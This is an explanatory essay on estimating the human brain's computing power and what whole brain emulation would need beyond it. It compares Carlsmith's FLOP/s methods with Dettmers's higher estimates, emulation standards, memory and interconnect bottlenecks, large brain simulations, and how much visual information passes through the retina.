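# Why emulating a human brain takes more than matching its computing power: senses, body regulation and integrated knowledge

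## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) have often started by comparing computers with the human brain. The forecaster estimates the number of operations the brain performs each second, N. They then extrapolate past growth in computing power to find the year, Y, when computers will reach N, and conclude that human-level AI will arrive around Y. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treats the forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as classic examples. N is usually measured in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

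Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast computer does nothing without software. Moravec argued that computing power still sets the pace of AI research. According to *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, a blog post by the machine learning researcher Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil argued that people can develop the software only once they have fast machines to develop it on. He therefore allowed about a decade between the hardware and the first human-level system. Dettmers grants that slow hardware has delayed AI before. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas about deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, but those ideas could not be put into practice until graphics processors were fast enough to run them.

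A long-running objection holds that N measures only a small part of what makes a brain hard to match. The objection has no canonical statement. It exists in several versions, and the fullest form draws on four premises about what a human brain does:

1. Sensory load: the brain takes in a large, continuous stream of signals from the eyes, ears, skin and other senses, and combines them fast enough to act on them.
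2. Control of movement: the brain steers a body with hundreds of muscles, and every movement changes what the senses deliver next.
3. Body regulation: the brain helps to keep heartbeat, temperature, blood sugar and much else within the range that life requires, and chemicals from the body in turn change how the brain works.
4. Integrated knowledge: a person draws on physical, social and linguistic knowledge together, often within a single conversation.

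The critic concludes that a computer performing N operations per second has matched the brain on one measure but may still lack most of what makes the brain capable. Y would then mark only a hardware milestone. Few people dispute the premises as descriptions of humans, but it is much less clear what they imply for machines.

### The nervous system in outline

An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down another fibre, the axon. That signal, called a spike or action potential, is a brief electrical pulse of nearly constant size, which the neuron usually fires when its internal charge passes a threshold. The junction between one neuron and the next is called a synapse. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending neuron releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which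 drift across a tiny gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

The brain and spinal cord form the central nervous system. The peripheral nervous system consists of the nerves that link them to the rest of the body, carrying sensory signals in and commands out to the muscles. One part, the autonomic nervous system, regulates organs that people do not deliberately control, such as the heart, the gut and the sweat glands. Hormones carry signals more slowly, because glands release them into the blood, which takes them to distant organs, including the brain. A model of the brain alone would need a substitute for all of these nerve and hormone signals.

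### Three claims inside one argument

Dettmers's version of the objection is entirely about computation. The usual estimate, which he attributes to Kurzweil, multiplies the number of neurons by the number of their synapses and by how often the neurons fire. Dettmers replies that this leaves out much of the brain's work, which happens inside single cells. Dendrites process incoming signals, neurons that stay silent still learn, and proteins and genes adjust a neuron's behaviour over minutes and hours. He offers a much larger figure as a lower bound, and concludes that a technological singularity, the runaway advance that some people expect once AI exceeds human intelligence, is unlikely in this century. Some of his support is loose. For instance, he writes that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about every year, so that Kurzweil in 2005 had less than one per cent of what was known when he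 was writing, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure that. Dettmers (2025) returned to the subject ten years later in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person). He says there that the debate lacks the perspective of "the physical reality of computation", so his focus is again on hardware.

The biologist Dennis Bray raised a different objection, according to SmartData Collective's second-hand account of his exchange with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Bray pointed to the brain's 100 billion neurons, whose connections are uncounted and poorly understood, and asked how people could model machines on something they do not understand. Sejnowski agreed that the complexity was daunting, but answered that the exponential growth of computing, and the learning that comes with it, would let scientists model the brain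 one step at a time. His answer relies on the same exponential growth as the forecasts, but faster computers alone would not provide the understanding that Bray said was missing.

Each neuron has its own mix of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane, so in principle each behaves in its own way. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, if this variety had no limit, measuring one neuron would reveal nothing about any other, and modelling a brain would look hopeless. The proposed solution is that neurons come in types, as animals come in species, so a modeller could study a sample of each type.

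These versions lead to different conclusions. They involve at least three claims, which people who argue about brains and computers often treat as one.

The undercount claim is that the brain computes more than the usual estimates allow. If it is true, only the date of the hardware forecast changes. If the real N is k times the estimate and computing power doubles every d years, Y comes d × log₂ k years later. *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a reply to Dettmers, gives his figure as 10²¹ FLOP/s and disputes it. That figure is a million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, which would take forty years at two years each. Dettmers also thinks Kurzweil's growth rate for hardware is out of date, and slower growth would lengthen the delay.

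The four premises give the undercount claim little support. An estimate that counts every neuron in the brain already includes those that handle vision, balance and body temperature, so listing more of the brain's jobs doesn't raise N. By Dettmers's figures, roughly three quarters of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which neuroscientists once thought computed only movement. To raise N, a critic has to show that neurons do more than the count assumes, as Dettmers tries to, or that cells outside the count do some of the work.

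The copying claim is that reproducing a brain takes things that no number of FLOP/s can supply, such as measurements of its wiring and chemistry, and a body or a substitute for one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe current models as severely short of data in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to model brains from the worm upwards. They also find that memory and the speed of links between processors, rather than raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project, ranks experimental data ahead of hardware and algorithms as the main barrier. The summary is partly a pitch to funders of data collection, which is a reason to discount its ranking somewhat, but the fuller survey supports it.

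The necessity claim is the stronger claim that any human-level AI would need what the copy needs. Unless it is true, we can infer little about when AI will match a brain from how hard a brain is to copy. The main reason to doubt it is Carlsmith's observation that the most efficient ways of performing a task need not resemble the brain's. Dettmers's conclusion depends on a similar claim about computation, since a large N delays AI only if AI has to do the brain's computation or something that takes about as much computing power. One reader commenting on *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* wrote that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if "AGI" is replaced with "whole brain emulation".

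A person can consistently accept the copying claim and reject the necessity claim. Schons (2025) comes close to doing so in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He lists many biological details that a faithful copy would need, but also writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have surpassed people in many cognitive tasks with an architecture unlike the brain's. Sensory load, movement, body regulation and integrated knowledge may each support one of the three claims without supporting the others, so each later section tests all three.

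### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish copying a brain from matching what it does, using standard terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation produces the same outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. Whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain.

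Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, if the brain still held it, or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. More text would narrow the range, and Schons expects the imitation to improve as the data grows, but the model would still be fitting the text rather than the mechanism that produced it.

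The diary example shows that imitation is a poor way to copy a particular person, but not whether a system without that person's memories could do the person's job.

Models built from neuroscience can also fail to emulate a brain. Dettmers complains that brain simulations count as successful when their overall pattern of activity resembles recordings from real tissue, even though nobody knows what the activity means and the model contains no memories. Such a network may match the statistics of a brain's spikes while reproducing little of their function.

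The phrase "at some chosen level of biological detail" leaves a lot open. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model must include before they will class it as an emulation at all. The wording is clearest on the project's website, where Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give five requirements. The model must:

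- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them;
- include a diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single point without dendrites or other shape;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The two versions of their work define a whole brain differently. The full document sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that meets either threshold is still only a candidate, and how closely its predictions match a real brain is a separate question.

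In his own guide, Schons, who led the project, uses a stricter standard that he calls biologically faithful emulation. He notes that no official definition exists. The table compares the two standards with pure simulation, the lowest grade on the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use.

| Feature | Pure simulation | Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|---|
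| Extent | A small circuit | Approximately all neurons | Whole brain in a virtual body |
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Accurate connectome | Verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Cell types | One | A diversity of types | Diverse neural and non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | No realistic neurons | At least point neurons | Neurons with many compartments |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds or less |
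| Changes in connections | None | No stated requirement | Full growth and pruning |
| Neuromodulators | None | No stated requirement | Interacting systems with feedback |

Neuromodulators, in the last row, are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells and for seconds to hours. A neuron model with many compartments divides the cell into connected parts, so different events can occur in different dendrites.

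The strength of the copying claim depends heavily on which standard a critic has in mind. A model could meet the minimal standard with no hormones, no body and no ability to learn, so meeting it would require no work on body regulation. Schons's standard requires a body and its chemistry from the start. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation should include the entire body, and they list hormones and neuromodulatory chemicals among the things that could prove necessary. When they describe connecting a model to a body or an environment, they expect it to receive signalling molecules such as hormones as well as light and sound.

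The minimal standard is also in tension with the undercount claim. It allows point neurons, which have no dendrites, while Dettmers bases much of his larger estimate on what dendrites do. If he is right, a model could qualify as a minimal emulation and still leave out much of the brain's computation. But much of the computation he adds is unnecessary for emulation if point neurons are accurate enough. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the choice of detail as an empirical matter and propose to settle it first in worms, fish larvae and flies, whose brains are small enough to measure far more completely than a human one.

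## How the brain's computing power is estimated, and what the figure omits

Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, so people estimate it by converting something they can measure, such as the number of synapses or the brain's energy use, into FLOP/s, using assumptions about which of the brain's activities matter. Carlsmith (2020) sorts these attempts into four methods in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus among them.

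Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs when the only example is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge is brick, the planner can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to it, but the planner can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. Carlsmith's figures are likewise amounts of computing power that should be enough to match the brain's task performance, not the minimum needed or a measurement of what the brain itself does.

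### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. He assumes that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

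The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron most plausibly fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. The number of spikes arriving at synapses is therefore:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

In the simplest models each arrival takes about one FLOP, since the computer only adds the strength of the synapse to a running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated:

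(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s again for 10¹¹ neurons. The upper end would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the ion channels that produce a spike, though he expects many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary. Adding the two parts at most doubles the total, a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because much of it happens slowly, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other signals, including slower chemical ones, to add comparatively little.

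The firing rate can be disputed, but it does not change the total much. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from patients. Four spikes per second would raise the top of the synaptic range to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The amount of computation to allow for each neuron is much more uncertain. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. Carlsmith notes that a model like theirs could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, which is ten thousand times his highest allowance. But the network is only one way to imitate a neuron, and a model that needs less computation might do equally well.

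There are also reasons to think that 10¹³ FLOP/s is more than enough. Groups of neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved within tight limits on volume, energy and genome size, and only through changes to existing designs. Carlsmith finds these reasons more persuasive than those for larger budgets. He adds that it is generally easier to show that a budget is sufficient than to show that it is necessary.

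### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose function a computer can already approximate. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. According to Carlsmith, Moravec took the retina's function to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second.

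To get from the retina to the brain, Moravec's figure needs a scaling factor. It could be the ratio of their masses, volumes, neuron counts, synapse counts or energy use, and the options run from about 10³ to 10⁶:

10⁹ calculations per second × (10³ to 10⁶) = 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Deep neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, and the same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers and suspects that the networks use many more FLOP/s than the task requires.

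Two estimates for the same piece of tissue therefore differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Some of that gap comes from Moravec's short description of what the retina does. Only at this step can a longer list of the brain's jobs raise N, because the accuracy of the functional method depends on how well it describes the part it starts from. The retina is also an unusual sample of the brain because it is more specialised than most brain tissue and changes less with experience.

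Carlsmith tries the visual cortex as well. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so keeping up with them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then makes two guesses. In his middle case, tasks like image classification take up 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which itself contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the relevant share of the brain is between 0.01% and 0.1%. He also supposes that matching human recognition in full would take 100 times the network's FLOP/s, because the networks of 2020 fell for altered images that would not fool a person and handled fewer categories. The result is:

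(10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100) ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", and the share is hard to define because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. To get an answer well above 10¹⁷, he would have to assume that the network, running at ten images per second, uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP/s needed to model 1% of the primary visual cortex. He takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

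### Energy and communication as checks

The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they perform a FLOP. An ideal computer using 8-bit numbers and the same power as the brain could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the multiplication circuits now in use, the limit is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

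Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s lies at the 8-bit ceiling. If the brain performed that many 8-bit operations the way ordinary computers do, it could not waste any energy. His figure could still be right, because the brain need not work by anything like FLOPs, and a digital computer might need many operations to imitate a process that uses very little of a cell's energy. Computation with very few erasures also seems possible in theory. Even so, several of the experts Carlsmith spoke to were quite confident that the FLOP/s needed to match the brain fall far below these limits, and he defers to them to some extent.

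The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith describes two examples without vouching for either. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the organisation that commissioned the study, loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than that of a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, used a standard test of how fast computers search through networks. It treated each spike at a synapse as one step of a search, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, which suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. This estimate is only partly independent of the mechanistic method, since both start from the same count of spikes at synapses. It is higher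 because supercomputers have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their communication capacity.

### Enough hardware, given the right software

Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his own subjective judgments. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

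A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so ten of them could in principle reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. They could not have run a human-level system that year, because no one had the software. Carlsmith repeats this caveat wherever he states the estimate, and says the right software may be very hard to create.

In machine learning, people produce most of that software by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played nearly five million games against itself during training. A forecast that included the computation used in training would partly measure how hard the software is to produce, since training turns computation and data into programs that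 nobody knows how to write by hand. But it would also need to predict what abilities a given kind of training produces, a question Carlsmith leaves open.

The four methods also leave out everything about a computer except its arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that memory is large enough, and data moves fast enough, to keep every processor busy. He does this to isolate FLOP/s, which he says are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling.

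### How the estimate grows with detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap ranks the possible levels of detail for an emulation, from networks of spiking neurons, through the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts, down to proteins and individual molecules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roadmap's estimates for a human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The range is wide because nobody knows which level a faithful copy requires.

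Common neuron models show how estimates in the lower part of that range are calculated. Zanichelli and colleagues give the FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. The last column of the table multiplies these figures by 1,000 milliseconds and 86 billion neurons to give the FLOP per second for all the brain's neurons, excluding synapses. It uses round values of 1,000 FLOP for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and 5,000 FLOP for one with five compartments.

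| Neuron model | What the computer tracks | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | Human brain in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage that triggers a spike at a threshold | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich, coarse time steps | The voltage and a recovery variable | 10 to 40 | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | The voltage and the ion channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 | About 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
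| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | The same in each of five parts of the cell | About 5,000 | About 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

The model that requires the least computation cannot produce bursts of spikes or a varying threshold. The Izhikevich model can produce bursts, but at high accuracy it requires as much computation as the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Five compartments are probably enough to include some of the computation in dendrites, which Dettmers says the usual estimates omit. Even this model requires only about four times the top of Carlsmith's range. However, highly detailed models divide a cell into hundreds of compartments, and the computation they require rises in proportion.

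At the smallest scale, molecular dynamics simulates the individual atoms of an ion channel. These simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at most, but much of what channels do takes milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to help indirectly, by supplying values for simpler models.

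The way a program handles synapses can matter more than the choice of neuron model. Most simulators advance in fixed steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and update every neuron and synapse at each step. At one FLOP per update, the brain's synapses alone would need:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (10,000 steps per second) × (1 FLOP) = 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Carlsmith's count for the same synapses begins at 10¹³ FLOP/s because he counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. An average synapse receives one spike per second or less, so it is inactive for nearly all of the 10,000 steps, but the computer updates it at every step anyway. Event-driven programs avoid most of that work by calculating only when something happens, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this lowers the total by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense, highly active networks, where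 keeping track of the events itself takes a lot of computation. Event-driven simulation also suits Hodgkin-Huxley neurons poorly because their state changes continuously. Much of the difference between published estimates can therefore come from how people write simulators rather than from disagreement about biology.

### Memory and the links between processors

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a model of a mouse brain needs 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s, plus 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory to hold the changing state of the cell and its synapses. For the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, this comes to around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia GPU, can perform that many operations per second but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven of them.

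Multiplying the mouse figures by 86 billion neurons gives a first estimate for a person:

- Arithmetic: about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Memory: about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), which would fill between 4,500 and 9,000 of the same GPUs.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that a human neuron needs as much memory as a mouse neuron. Synapses take up much of that memory, and their number per neuron differs between species. In one study cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mouse cortex, so 2.6 petabytes may be too high. But estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the upper end would raise the memory estimate.

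The arithmetic figure is probably too low for an ordinary simulator. Fifteen kilobytes hold about 3,750 32-bit numbers. If most of these describe synapses, updating them 10,000 times per second would take at least 37 million FLOP/s per neuron, about nine times the upper mouse figure. Zanichelli and colleagues' description of the human requirement also suggests that the figure is too low. They say the five-compartment model would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the AI company xAI originally built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Those GPUs could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and the scaled-up mouse figure is less than half a per cent of that. The scaled-up memory figure is much closer to the cluster's memory, because 100,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 8 petabytes.

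*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a similar amount of data using a different method. It assumes 170 trillion synapses and about 100 bits to describe each one, including its strength, type and position on the dendrite. This gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly 2 petabytes. The two figures agree partly by luck, since this one is the size of a description of the wiring and the mouse figure is the working memory of a running model. But both make petabytes a reasonable order of magnitude for a model with simplified cells.

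Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model named after him, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic strengths in his brain simulation, which was more than he had. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved memory but required extra arithmetic. This works only if a rule generates the wiring. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store the wiring, because it carries what that person has learned.

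Computers have become less suited to simulating brains. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold, memory access speed 1.6-fold and the speed of links between processors 1.4-fold. At these rates, over twenty years arithmetic becomes about 59,000 times faster, memory access 110 times and links 29 times. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In 2004 the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory for 41 trillion FLOP/s, or about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American machine, has 5.4 petabytes for 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 0.003 bytes per FLOP/s. Based on the mouse estimates, a brain model needs between 0.008 and 0.05 bytes per FLOP/s, so it would fill El Capitan's memory while leaving most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

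Communication between processors also limits how fast a brain model can run. The model has to be spread over thousands of processors, and a neuron on one of them may send spikes to neurons on many others. The processors need to exchange these spikes regularly before they can go on. If the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it can keep up with a living brain only by completing each step in that time, including the time that messages spend in transit. Adding processors reduces the arithmetic each one does, but it doesn't make the messages travel faster. A 2020 study cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and delays between processors were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it examined, particularly when each neuron had many inputs.

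Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of spiking neurons, reduce the traffic by handling events only as they occur. Intel's Hala Point system has more than 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. The human brain has well over 1,000 per neuron, even on the lowest estimate.

### The largest simulations

Researchers were arguing over what counts as simulating a brain well before computers could simulate one at human scale. In 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with more than a billion neurons and nearly ten trillion synapses. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, objected in an open letter that the model's neurons were points without branches or realistic ion channels, and that calling it a cat-scale simulation misled the public.

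Blue Brain followed Markram's standard. Its most recent large model, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons of 60 shapes and 14.2 billion synapses. The neurons have many compartments, and their ion channels reproduce recordings from real cells. No one had mapped the wiring of that tissue, so the project placed model cells in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close together, and pruned the connections until their density matched experiments. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac pointed out that such a network is realistic only in a statistical sense. Although Blue Brain's cells were far more detailed than IBM's, the model was no closer to copying any particular animal's brain.

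Later teams ran much larger models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two at or near human scale. The table lists them alongside a detailed 2025 model of the mouse cortex.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons | 578 times |
| Digital Twin Brain, 14,012 GPUs (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 65 to 119 times |
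| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Branching cells with compartments | Up to 32 times |

Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues in Japan compared the resting firing rates of different cell types in the cerebellum model with experimental data. They also tested whether the model could produce a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. During the reflex, the firing rate of the model's Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, compared with 20 to 100 in animal studies. This tests the model's function, but only for a single reflex, and the cerebellum has many other jobs.

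The Digital Twin Brain, built by Lu and colleagues, has as many neurons as a human brain but at most half as many synapses. Its 14,012 GPUs have 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 224 terabytes in total. This is less than a fifth of the memory that the mouse estimates suggest, and leaves fewer than five bytes per synapse. Lu and colleagues took the density of neurons and the broad pattern of connections from brain scans, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's functional MRI scan, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The fitted model's signals correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex, and its predictions of how people rated the emotional content of images correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. Each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different networks could match it equally well. The 0.75 correlation is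 also weaker evidence of a match because Lu and colleagues had fitted the model to scans of the same kind.

A network built at Germany's Jülich Research Centre for the JUPITER supercomputer comes closer to the brain's density of connections. It has 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, an average of 5,000 per neuron, compared with about 560 in the Digital Twin Brain. The human cortex has fewer neurons, about 16 billion, but more connections, an estimated 164 trillion.

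The Fugaku simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each one. A Japanese and American team modelled 86 connected regions of the mouse cortex and followed electrical signals through the branches of individual cells (University of Electro-Communications, 2025, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*). The team took the cells' properties and pattern of connections from two databases at the Allen Institute in Seattle. According to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, the computer needed no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

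The neurons are still simplified. The simulation ran on a program called Neulite, whose website specifies a "perisomatic" model. This normally means the active ion channels are near the cell body and the dendrites only conduct signals passively. If so, the model includes the shape of the dendrites but little of the computation that Dettmers attributes to them. The University of Electro-Communications presents the run as a technical milestone and mentions no comparison with recordings from living mice. Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of this project too, called it "only the first step".

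Simulations like these also take up far more computing capacity than the idealised estimates imply. Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so in 32 seconds it could perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, or over a trillion for each simulated neuron. The five-compartment model in the earlier table needs about five million. Some of the difference comes from finer biological detail, and some is capacity that stood idle while processors waited for data. The K computer's cerebellum simulation used point neurons, for which the table gives at most 40,000 operations. The machine had a capacity of 11.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and took 578 seconds to simulate one second, so it had nearly 100 million operations available for each neuron. Updating synapses also accounts for part of that gap, but these cells had only about 80 synapses each.

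If the computing power needed for the Fugaku model grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in real time at the same level of detail would take a machine with a peak of about 10²³ FLOP/s. That is a hundred million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match what a person can do. Better software would lower the figure, while modelling active dendrites would raise it. Even with that much computing power, a scaled-up Fugaku model would not qualify as a minimal emulation. It covers only the cortex, which contains about a seventh of a mouse's neurons, and nobody has yet mapped the complete wiring of a mouse or human brain.

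## Sensory input: how much arrives and how it is combined

The first of the four premises is that a brain takes in a very large stream of sensory signals. Most of the figures people quote are for vision, and they range from about ten million to more than a billion bits per second for one eye, partly because people measure at different points along the visual pathway.

### From light to the optic nerve

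Light first acts on the photoreceptors, which are rods for dim light and cones for brighter light and colour. A photoreceptor's voltage varies continuously with the light, without spikes, and it signals to bipolar cells, which signal to the retinal ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells adjust the signal at these two steps, according to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*. The ganglion cells convert the result into spikes. Their axons form the optic nerve, and most of them lead to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which relays the signal to the visual cortex.

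Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that one human cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye has about 6 million cones, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve has only about a million axons. A strong stimulus can drive them at an average of 50 spikes per second, and a common rule of thumb allows 2 bits per spike:

(1 million axons) × (50 spikes per second) × (2 bits per spike) = 100 million bits per second

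Zheng and Meister treat this as a ceiling, so the retina has already shrunk the stream by a factor of ten or more. It can do this because neighbouring points in an image usually look alike, and many ganglion cells respond mainly to differences between a small patch and its surroundings, or to changes over time. The retina also keeps much less detail away from the centre of gaze. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter in a line of print and counting how many letters on either side are legible.

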